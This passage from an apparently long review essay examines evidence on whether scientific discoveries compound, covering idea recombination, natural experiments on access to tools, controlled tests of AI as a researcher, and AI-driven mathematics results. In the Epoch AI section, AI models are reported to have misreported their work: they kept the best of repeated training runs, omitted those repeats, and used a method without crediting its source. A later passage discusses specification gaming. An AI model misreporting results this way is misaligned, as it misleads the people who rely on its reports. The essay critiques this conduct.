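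Citation counts may also exaggerate the value of work that crosses fields, because more people are in a position to cite it. Nobel Prize-winning papers in medicine had unusually surprising keywords, but the journals they cited were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans attribute this to disciplines giving prizes for advances within their own boundaries and undervaluing work from outside. It's also possible that the committees are right and citation counts overrate work that crosses fields.

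If distant combinations are rare mainly because few people know both fields, a computer might find some that everyone has missed. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas, which make about 3.35 million sets of three. One model estimated whether three ideas fitted together, and another estimated whether any existing group of researchers was well placed to combine them. Using only papers from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of the sets, and these appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For combinations that were strictly new, the best rate was only 3.24 times chance. Both rates measure what researchers went on to try, which may differ from what turned out to be useful.

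### New drugs from old parts

Drug molecules allow a more direct measurement because chemists can identify their parts. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, studied the functional groups in patented allergy drugs. These are small clusters of atoms that give a molecule particular properties. Teng counted a drug as novel if it contained a functional group that no earlier drug in the data had used, and as a recombination if it joined known groups in a new way.

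Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of the new drugs were recombinations and 13% were novel, a share that fell over time. Companies may have neglected the search for new parts because reusing old ones was easier. Alternatively, recombination may have kept progress going while useful new parts were running out.

Teng builds the second explanation into an economic model. As the stock of known functional groups grows, a group that is new to one company is more likely to have been used already by another. Novel drugs therefore become rarer, but the growing stock offers more combinations. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% at first and eventually to zero. The fall to zero depends on the assumption that new groups keep getting harder to find, so crowding out remains possible. Teng also found that, among drugs that reached clinical trials, novel ones received more citations from later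 patents and raised their company's share price by more. A shift away from novelty could therefore be harmful even if recombination continues.

Similarly, in the model, policies that reward novel drugs boost growth more at first, but the effect fades, while policies that reward recombination raise the long-run growth rate. These results come from one type of drug and one definition of novelty. Under that definition, a molecule made of familiar groups counts as a recombination even if it treats the disease in an entirely new way.

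### Ideas that compete

Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, disagree with the whole approach. They argue that an idea becomes a breakthrough by doing the same job as an existing idea better, as Einstein's account of space and time did when it replaced Newton's. They say joining distant ideas usually produces something different that replaces neither of them, such as a microwave oven with a built-in television. If they are right, AI that is good at finding combinations will mostly make small innovations.

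Li and colleagues studied 34.8 million papers published between 1900 and 2010. They selected the disruptive ones, which later authors tend to cite without also citing the sources behind them, and matched each with the most influential work in its reference list. The two belonged to the same field in 48% of cases, 24 times the rate expected by chance. Papers whose references came from more distant fields were less disruptive in every discipline, period and team size. They also compared early and later versions of 3,382 papers. Papers whose range of references broadened between versions became less disruptive.

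A new idea can compete with an older one and still combine others. Edison's light bulb competed with the gas lamp, and it combined a filament, a vacuum pump and a supply of electricity. So a breakthrough's parts may come from other fields even when it belongs to the same field as the work it replaced.

The disruption score may also fall for reasons unrelated to the paper's idea. When a paper cites several bodies of work, later authors have more sources to cite alongside it, and every such citation lowers the paper's score. If reviewers ask for extra references before publication, the score can drop even though the discovery hasn't changed.

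Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that combining ideas will produce a theory as revolutionary as relativity. But low disruption scores are weak evidence against cascades. Citation counts are better evidence, despite their faults, because they roughly measure how much later researchers used a discovery.

### What comes before a new field

New fields matter to the argument because their first problems are often easy. Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2017), in *How Are Topics Born?*, looked for signs of a new research topic in the years before it had a name. They used 3 million computer science papers and chose 75 topics whose names first appeared between 2000 and 2010. For each one, they identified the older topics that most often appeared with it after its debut. They then measured whether those older topics had been becoming more closely linked in the five years before the debut.

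The strength of a link between two topics depends on how many papers cover both. If there are 1,000 papers about the web, 500 about artificial intelligence and 100 about both, the shared papers make up 10% of the first topic and 20% of the second. The link's strength is the harmonic mean of these two shares, an average that is closer to the smaller number, which here is about 13%. Salatino and colleagues combined the link strengths in every group of three connected topics and calculated how quickly the combined values rose.

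The links grew significantly faster around the future topics than around 100 established ones. Before "semantic web" appeared in 2001, for instance, papers on the web increasingly also dealt with information retrieval, artificial intelligence and ways of representing knowledge. Before "cloud computing" appeared in 2006, the topics becoming more closely linked included web services and grid computing, which joins many computers to work on one task. The size of the difference varied by topic. "Service discovery" scored 0.455 in a year when the established topics averaged 0.156, while "sentiment analysis" scored 0.349 against an average of 0.273.

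Salatino and colleagues knew which topics had emerged and used this to decide where to look. They compared those topics with established ones, not with groups of topics that converged but produced nothing, so the study can't show how often convergence leads to a new field. Salatino attempted the harder test of forecasting in a doctoral thesis, *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019), using a program that detects converging topics. In a test on 1,408 topics that appeared between 2000 and 2011, the program found more of them than any of four other methods did, and a larger share of its forecasts were correct.

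Similar convergence occurred outside computer science. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida, 2026) measured how sharply the older work cited by each of three research areas was divided into separate groups. The divisions weakened as each area took shape. In superstring theory, a branch of theoretical physics, this happened around the time of a well-known breakthrough in the mid-1980s. In a branch of machine learning that deals with networks, the divisions strengthened again from 2022, probably because researchers had begun to specialise. All three areas were known successes, so this study also leaves out attempts that failed.

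Both studies identify a field by what its authors write and cite, which doesn't show whether its problems were easier to solve. A new name can spread through thousands of papers without a single easy discovery. New fields can make up for falling research productivity in old ones only if a year of work achieves more in the new field than it would have in the old.

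## Natural experiments on access to ideas and tools

Papers that cite the best recent research tend to be more successful, but this doesn't show that their authors did better work because they read it. One example, from the economics website VoxEU, is the physicists behind the quantum revolution, who were highly productive and mostly cited one another. Their citations would look much the same whether they learned a great deal from each other's papers or would have succeeded without them.

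Economists get closer to cause and effect when an outside event suddenly changes some researchers' access to an idea or tool but not others'. In such a natural experiment, they compare how much each group's output changed. Suppose a tool becomes free, and citations to papers about it rise from 10 a year to 12. Over the same years, citations to papers about similar tools that were always free fall from 10 to 8, as citations usually do when papers age. If citations to the first group would also have fallen to 8 without free access, as seems likely, then free access raised them by half, not by a fifth.

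### Scientists cut off from enemy research

When the First World War began in 1914, scientists on the two sides lost touch with each other's work. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but by 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept German scientists out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those held in 1925. The boycott officially ended in 1926.

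*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied how World War I's disruption of international science affected 8,734 university scientists. It compared fields that had relied on leading research from future enemy countries with fields that had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on German research. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research were to work from future enemy countries, compared with 6% for American biologists.

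After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Italian physicists, who depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, published 55% fewer papers than they would have if all their leading sources had been Italian. The loss was about twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. This fits the idea that a few discoveries lead to far more later research than the rest do.

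The scientists who lost access also seem to have had fewer new ideas. Iaria and colleagues counted words that had never appeared in a paper's title before, such as "isotope" and "magnetron", and searched for them in American patents granted 15 to 30 years later. Scientists who had relied on enemy research introduced fewer new words, and fewer that later appeared in patents. Their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, already tiny, fell to about zero.

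The decline began soon after 1914 and had not reversed by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before. Compounding could explain this, because a scientist who misses one idea also misses the work that would have followed from it. But the decline could also have come from scientists losing foreign colleagues or changing subjects.

Wars disrupt science in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tried to rule these out. The result held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they adjusted for deaths in each country. Citations to foreign papers from before the war did not drop, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer papers and weren't simply refusing to cite the enemy. But scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries appeared to lose about half as much as those who had relied on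 enemy research, and on the main measure this difference could be due to chance. The data therefore don't cleanly separate the loss of enemy research from the general difficulty of relying on foreign research in wartime.

### Mice that became cheaper to use

Biologists study human diseases in mice with altered genes, and by the 1990s they had three main ways of engineering them. The University of Utah had a patent on "knock-out" mice, which lack a chosen gene, but didn't enforce it. Researchers could buy these mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit, for roughly what it cost to supply them. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on the other two kinds: Onco mice, which carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can switch off a gene in a single organ.

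DuPont's licence required researchers to report on their experiments every year and gave the company a share of the revenue from any resulting product. In 1998 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an agreement with DuPont that let academic researchers use Cre-lox mice under a simple, free licence, and a 1999 agreement did the same for Onco mice.

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) tracked citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse. Biologists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it. After the agreements, yearly citations to the 130 papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice rose about 30% relative to papers on knock-out mice and mice with natural mutations. Those 130 papers averaged 12 to 15 citations a year, so the gain was three or four extra citing papers a year for each mouse.

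The effect grew over time. Murray and colleagues allowed two years for new research to reach print, then found a rise of 22% over the next three years and 43% after that. They also tried allowing for a separate trend in citations to the DuPont mice, in case these were already growing faster. With that trend included, the rise was about 15% at first and grew by about 5% a year, according to lecture slides by Aghion (2016), *Économie de la science*.

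Most of the extra citations came from newcomers. Murray and colleagues checked whether each citing paper's senior author, institution, journal and keywords had appeared in earlier citations to the same mouse:

| Part of the citing paper | Change if new to that mouse | Change if already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
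| Keywords | +26% | −8% |

The rise for familiar authors and the fall for familiar keywords were both small enough to be due to chance. If researchers had only done more of the same work, familiar keywords should also have become more common. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) shows the same change for mice introduced between 1992 and 1994. New keywords for the knock-out mice kept declining as the papers aged, while those for the DuPont mice increased after 1999.

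The type of new work depended on what had held researchers back. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, and the agreement led to more basic research with them. Onco mice were already available from the Jackson Laboratory, but anyone who developed a product with one risked a claim from DuPont. Removing that risk led to more applied research.

In the published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no decline in the creation of new mice after patents were weakened. Weaker patents might have discouraged this work, since patents are supposed to encourage invention.

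Some of the gain may have come from biologists who switched from knock-out mice to Cre-lox mice, which shifts citations from one to the other without adding any research. The knock-out papers received about 40,000 citations a year in total, and the DuPont papers gained at most about 500. Even if all 500 came from switching, citations to the knock-out papers would have fallen by only about 1%, too little to notice. The keywords have a similar limitation, because a topic that is new for one mouse may be familiar to biologists who use another.

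### Genes under a private licence

The public Human Genome Project released its data freely, but a private company, Celera, sequenced some genes first and sold access to its data under licence. Celera's control of a gene lasted until the public project sequenced it too, which took up to two years.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) compared the genes Celera had restricted with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The products were mainly genetic tests, so the restrictions affected medicine as well as research. The comparison would exaggerate the effect if the public project had reached the most promising genes first. That is less likely because the two projects' different sequencing methods partly determined which one reached a gene first.

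The gap persisted after the genes became free. If the restrictions had only postponed research, the Celera genes should eventually have caught up. Early papers on a gene may have made further papers easier, as the compounding argument predicts. But biologists tend to keep studying genes that are already well known, because funders and reviewers are familiar with them. If this habit explains the gap, a scientist who avoided a Celera gene probably worked on another one, and biology as a whole lost much less than 20% to 30%.

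Legal protection doesn't always have this effect. In 2019 Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents made no important difference to later research on average, possibly because a patent has to disclose the invention, whereas Celera's licence restricted the data.

### A games console and early computers

In November 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a motion-sensing camera costing about $150, for its Xbox games console. Within days, hobbyists had worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer. Engineers could now use a cheap device to track people and objects automatically, which had previously taken specialised equipment and a lot of work.

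Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, found that after Kinect arrived, researchers produced more and worked on more varied subjects, further from their earlier work. The effects were stronger among researchers who had not published on motion sensing before. Automation therefore helped people enter the field as well as speeding up those already in it. But newcomers choose to enter a field, so some might have changed direction without Kinect.

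The computer itself affected many more fields. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced 2,200 computers installed at 184 American universities up to 1970. Papers that mentioned computers appeared as soon as a university had one, mostly in subjects where people had been doing long calculations by hand, so computers first sped up existing lines of research.

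Papers that used computers received 20% more citations than comparable papers and were nearly 50% more likely to be among the top 1%. Part of this advantage came from later authors citing them as standard sources for methods and concepts, which suggests that one tool led to others. However, ambitious scientists may have been the first to use computers, which could also explain some of the advantage. A stricter analysis compared subfields that needed a lot of calculation with others at the same university, before and after the computer arrived. In the physical sciences, the calculation-heavy subfields gained about 15% in publications and 22% in citations, though some of that gain may reflect scientists switching subfields.

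### From health grants to company patents

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied a change in the supply of research rather than in access to it. Panels of specialists score applications for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, fund the grants. An application's success therefore depends partly on which other applications happen to compete for the same institute's money. As a result, some areas of research get more funding than others of similar quality.

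In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues reported that an extra $10 million in funding for a research area led to about 2.7 additional patents by companies, or roughly one for every two or three grants. About half of these patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for, which suggests that funders who count only results in their own disease area miss them. Of these studies, this one gives the most direct evidence that research in one field benefits another, though both fields are within medicine.

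### What a 30% increase does to a chain

The natural experiments give good evidence that insights and tools unlock further work. They provide much less evidence about whether discovery sustains itself, because they measure a percentage change in follow-up work, and the effect of that change depends on the multiplication factor, k, beforehand. Suppose better access raises k by 30% at every step of a chain:

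| k before | k after | Average discoveries per chain before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 5 | No limit |

None of the studies measured k before the change. The NIH agreements also made only one kind of tool cheaper. A biologist who used an Onco mouse to find a promising drug target didn't get easier access to whatever the next step required. If k is 0.7 and only the first step improves by 30%, the average chain grows from 3.3 discoveries to 4.0, compared with 11 if every step improves by that much.

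Citations to the DuPont mice may have kept rising because each new line of research attracted more researchers. But they could also have kept rising because news of the free licence spread slowly and laboratories took years to start new projects. Murray and colleagues counted papers that cited the original mouse, but did not track later work that built on those papers.

The tools were also unusually important, so an average based on them, like one based on the famous discoveries that historians trace, would probably be too high for discoveries in general.

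The number of researchers also matters, because when a mouse or a gene becomes easier to study, some of the people who take it up leave other work undone. This objection applies less to the wartime study, because Iaria and colleagues counted a scientist's papers in leading journals on any subject, so a change of topic alone would not appear as a loss. Azoulay and colleagues' result also helps here, because a larger budget can pay for additional work instead of only redirecting existing work. Their figure of 2.7 patents applies to human researchers at current levels of funding, and the return could fall if research effort became many times larger.

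## Controlled tests of AI as a researcher

Natural experiments measure how much more human researchers produce when an idea or tool becomes easier to get. AI systems can also do some of the research themselves. In most chains of discovery, somebody has an idea, tests it, judges whether the result is worth pursuing, and builds the next project on it. If AI speeds up only some of these steps, the others limit how fast the whole process can go.

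Several groups have tested AI on these steps, fixing the task, budget and scoring method in advance. Nearly all the tests involve AI research or mathematics, where the work can be done entirely on computers. Results could be quite different in fields that depend on laboratories.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked 49 specialists in language processing to write research proposals. A language model wrote proposals on the same topics, and 79 specialists scored both sets without knowing the source. The AI proposals averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the human ones. Many of the human writers came up with their idea on the spot, so people may be able to do better.

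The result changed once people carried out the ideas. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned proposal, then wrote a short paper about it. When blind reviewers scored the papers, scores fell far more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. This erased the AI ideas' advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. It is hard to tell from a proposal whether a method will work, and a method that doesn't work rarely makes later discoveries easier.

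The language model also generated many duplicates, and only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct. If copies of one model mostly generate the same ideas, a huge increase in research effort could produce only a small increase in new ones, an extreme case of stepping on toes.

Artiles and colleagues made some progress on this problem with a program that looks for combinations that no existing group of researchers is well placed to try. Its 300 proposals were more varied than those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two leading models of early 2026. In blind ratings, people scored the program's proposals about as highly as those from the best rival method. The rivals were all AI methods, so these results don't show how the proposals compare with human ones.

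All the ideas in that test came from research on language models. In *Discovery by Dreaming*, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) tried to join ideas from distant fields, starting from the theory that a dreaming brain recombines memories of unrelated events. One of their programs stores claims from different sciences, pairs claims from two fields, and has a language model look for a connection. The connections passed an independent check for all five pairs of fields. When the researchers scrambled the pairs, at most one in five passed. Five pairs is a very small sample, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

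Zahn and colleagues also trained language models on material that combined different fields. Under matched conditions, the training changed three models' scores by at most 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A different setting raised a small model's score by 5.6 points, but larger models gained nothing. So far there is little evidence that AI can reliably find useful links between distant fields. A connection that looks genuine may also fail to produce results, as many of the AI proposals in the Stanford study did.

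### Matching a method that people had found

One way to test the whole process is to take a recent human discovery and see whether AI can make an equally good one without having seen it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The human discovery was a training method called SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Language models often learn to program by writing many programs and getting a single mark for each, such as pass or fail. SDPO also uses the error messages. The model processes its attempt again with the error message included, and training shifts the original model towards the improved predictions.

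Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

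Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so even a useless method will appear to work. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its repeats.

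Misleading results matter more in a chain of discoveries than in a single project. If a researcher believes a false result, the next project starts from a mistake, and the time spent on it is probably wasted. If people have to check every result, the speed of checking limits the speed of progress.

The training data of two newer models included SDPO, so Epoch AI could test whether they could carry out the idea without having to come up with it. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't credit in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but dropped it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, so coming up with ideas was not the only obstacle.

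The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because it measures them against a human success, SDPO. Many people who look for a better training method find nothing, and they rarely publish their failures. A fairer standard would be the average result of human teams that start from the same point with the same resources.

### Two unpublished questions

Epoch AI's task gave the AI a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested questions for which even the right measure was uncertain. They gave an AI agent (a system that can plan and carry out many steps by itself) the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked original authors to grade the papers it wrote. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model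 that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was prepared for.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly all the technical faults themselves. Before the test, most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' early approaches.

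The agents ran into trouble when experiments failed. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as the results were disappointing. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours. Although it had 110 hours left, it didn't try another and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours.

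AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, although the work needed better experiments or a fresh start. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol used up the money in just over two days but produced most of the same faults.

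Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could explain a slightly low score, but probably not two clear rejections for faults that AI reviewers also found.

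The test may still understate what the best systems could do. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. That restriction could also have affected Fable 5's result in Epoch AI's test.

### Tasks with a score

AI has done much better on tasks where a program can score every attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten behaviours were measurable, so the agents could quickly find out whether a change had helped.

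Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave an agent 11,000 hours of chip time to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. The agent's mixture raised the model's score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's own team had used more than 200,000 hours on the work behind the 58.8% score. The agent built on what the team had learned, so these figures don't show that it was eighteen times as efficient. It also ran experiments to challenge some of the team's conclusions.

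Other scored tests measure how quickly a program can train a neural network. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 beat the speed record for training a small network that sorts pictures, while older models mostly made shallow changes. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, and told them that a better method existed. Some models did far better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method.

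Scores can also mislead. "Specification gaming", a term in the title of the picture-sorting test, means following a rule literally while defeating its purpose. The repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test are another example, because they raised the score without improving the method.

People also work faster on scored tasks when they have a better AI assistant. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment by the AI evaluation organization METR, gave people eight hours of working time to speed up a training program and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The experiment shows that a newer model can shorten a research step, but progress on this task was easy to measure.

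### Why a reliable check makes such a difference

A score lets an AI system detect a failed attempt and try again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) helps show how much this matters, though its figures come from the company's internal records, not a controlled test. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

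Suppose a project consists of ten such tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success. If nobody can tell whether a task has gone wrong until the end, all ten succeed in only about 1 project in 2,400. If a reliable check follows each task, the same agent can repeat the task until it succeeds. That takes about 2.2 attempts per task on average, or 22 for the whole project.

Real tasks are less favourable than this, because an agent that fails once may fail again for the same reason. But the example explains how the same systems can set records on one kind of task and write poor papers on another. In open-ended research, nobody can tell after each step whether it was in the right direction. Kirgis and colleagues' agents needed to recognise when a weak experiment had provided very little evidence, and they had no program to check this for them.

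The effect of this weakness on progress is uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving known scores. A field could advance quickly if people choose good measures and AI systems improve the scores on them. Choosing the measure would then be the difficult part, and a poor choice would misdirect a great deal of research effort.

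### Judging proposals and judging proofs

AI could do more open-ended research if it could judge which projects were worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, while *TASTE* estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would average 50% and would reach 60% on 92 pairs about once in 26 tries. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. This kind of judgment hasn't obviously improved along with other abilities.

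Small differences in judgment add up when a researcher has many proposals to choose from. Imagine a knockout contest between 16 proposals, in which the best one has to win four comparisons. A judge who is right 77% of the time picks it in 35% of contests. At 60%, the figure falls to 13%, and random choice would give 6%. (The best proposal would do better if most of the others were obviously bad.)

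Another weakness is in judging novelty. Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes the model as poorly calibrated about what is new. A system that mistakes old ideas for new ones may spend its time rediscovering what people already know.

Human judgment isn't very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. Science has progressed despite fallible judges, partly because many people with different opinions pursue different projects. But copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake.

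AI is a much better judge of mathematical proofs. *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Google's models on 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. Within a system that organises many attempts, the models proved 54% and 55% of the theorems. One model then wrote eight critiques of the other's proof for each theorem, and the system kept that proof if at least five critiques approved it. This raised the success rate to 71%, compared with the 77% that perfect choices would have given.

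An automatic grader marked these proofs by comparing them with the correct ones, and it agreed with experts more than 90% of the time. The contrast with *TASTE* suggests that difficulty alone doesn't determine how well AI does. Many of these theorems are hard, but a proof can be checked for errors as soon as it is written, while the value of a research proposal may not become clear for years.

### A rediscovery without internet access

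Proving a theorem can require open-ended exploration, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. The Stellar Colosseum system first generates many possible strategies, sometimes more than a hundred. Other copies of the model look for flaws in each one, and the system combines the surviving ideas and records the objections. It divides a proof into sections only when one strategy is definite enough. It saves useful results and failed approaches in a shared directory so that later rounds can build on them.

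Lin and colleagues ran the system on Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly the same distance apart. An internal OpenAI model had already disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system went through 15 rounds of exploration and produced a 22-page draft that used the same central construction as OpenAI's solution.

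Turning off the internet stops a model from looking up an answer, but the model may still remember it from training. Gemini 3.1 Pro had probably never seen OpenAI's result, which dates from 2026, because Google released the model early that year and training data usually end some months before release. A later update could have added newer material, though. The 15 rounds look more like searching than remembering, but they don't rule out memory, because a model can know about something and still fail to reproduce it, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO.

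Lin and colleagues knew the solution when they chose the problem, so they knew that the conjecture was false and that an AI system could disprove it. Mathematicians without this knowledge may spend years trying to prove a false statement. The run is good evidence that a second AI system could find the disproof, but it doesn't show how often such a system would succeed on problems whose answers nobody knows.

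### Chains that take years

The tests of AI research last from a few hours to a few days, and most end with a single result. They can show that AI can supply a step in a chain of discovery, but not how many further discoveries that step makes possible, so they don't measure the multiplication factor, k.

Graders in a short test might also reject research that later proves important. Even after six years of Francisco Mojica's work on CRISPR, a grader would have had little reason to expect it to lead to a new way to edit genes.

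Long chains also require researchers to learn from experience. Epoch AI tested this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated board game that models are unlikely to know well from training. Kirgis and colleagues report that leading models played no better after 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes on what they learned. The Stellar Colosseum system did use its notes over 15 rounds, but only on one problem with a precise goal. Neither test lasted long enough to show whether AI systems could develop a new field, where researchers have to decide what the problems are.

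Results like these also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. By the time a year-long test finished, the models it tested would be several generations old. A failure might then be weak evidence about current systems, although a success would still be evidence of what AI can do.

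A more direct test of compounding would give two large groups of AI agents the same field and budget for a year. Agents in one group could use one another's results, while those in the other could use only what people knew at the start. If discoveries compound, the first group's lead should keep growing. Researchers could then estimate k by tracing which results depended on earlier ones, including in the estimate the many that led to no further results.

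## AI results in mathematics and computer science, and what followed

Mathematics offers a partial substitute for a year-long controlled test of whether AI discoveries compound, which nobody has yet run. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures. Mathematical papers cite the earlier results they use, so readers can trace what each AI result led to.

One mathematical result can lead to others in two ways. Mathematicians often prove conditional theorems, which hold if some unproved statement is true. When somebody proves that statement, all the theorems that depend on it become unconditional at once. A proof can also contain a method that helps solve other problems. This is slower, because somebody has to understand the method, notice where else it applies and adapt it. But the argument for compounding relies mostly on methods, since a method can keep producing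 results that nobody had worked on before.

### Random chains of divisors

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that came from the output of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model. The method concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 6, 10 and 15, but 3 and 12 can't both belong to one.

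The mathematician Paul Erdős measured a primitive set by adding up 1/(a × ln a) for every member a. For the primes, the total is about 1.637. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is very large, the total can't be much more than 1. The best upper bound before 2026 was about 1.4.

The new method uses a random walk that starts at a large number and repeatedly divides by a randomly chosen factor until it reaches 1. The factor is always a prime or a power of a prime, and logarithms determine its probability. From 12, the walk goes to 4 with probability ln 3/ln 12, or about 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability ln 2/ln 12 each, or about 28%. One possible walk is 12, 4, 2, 1.

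Every number on a walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. Its probabilities of passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the walk starts high enough, the probability that it passes through a large number n is almost exactly 1/(n × ln n), which is the quantity Erdős added up. So the total for a primitive set of large numbers can't be much more than 1.

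Earlier proofs had in effect always removed the largest prime factor, which leaves nothing to chance. Random walks and the logarithmic probabilities were both standard tools, but apparently nobody had joined them for this purpose since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Variations on the walk then settled several other questions:

| Question | Result | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
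| Do primitive sets of large numbers have totals near 1 at most? | Yes, as conjectured in 1966 | GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof by itself |
| Do large enough sets contain long chains in which each number divides the next? | Yes, as conjectured in 1966 | A similar run produced the first proof |
| Is the Banks–Martin conjecture true for odd primes? | Yes (it was already known to fail if 2 is included) | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
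| Can a primitive set of even numbers have a larger total than the number 2 alone? | No | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| Do the primes have the largest total of any primitive set? | Yes, by a shorter proof than the existing one | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted, with people supplying key steps |

Przemek Chojecki then used GPT-5.4 and similar methods to answer another of Erdős's questions, and other mathematicians found versions of the results for polynomials and permutations. One idea thus made a group of problems easier, so it counts as an insight in the sense used here, though the group is fairly small. Alexeev and colleagues could not extend the method to sets of numbers that are only approximately primitive, because those sets have no comparable system of divisors to walk through.

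### Number theory in a geometry problem

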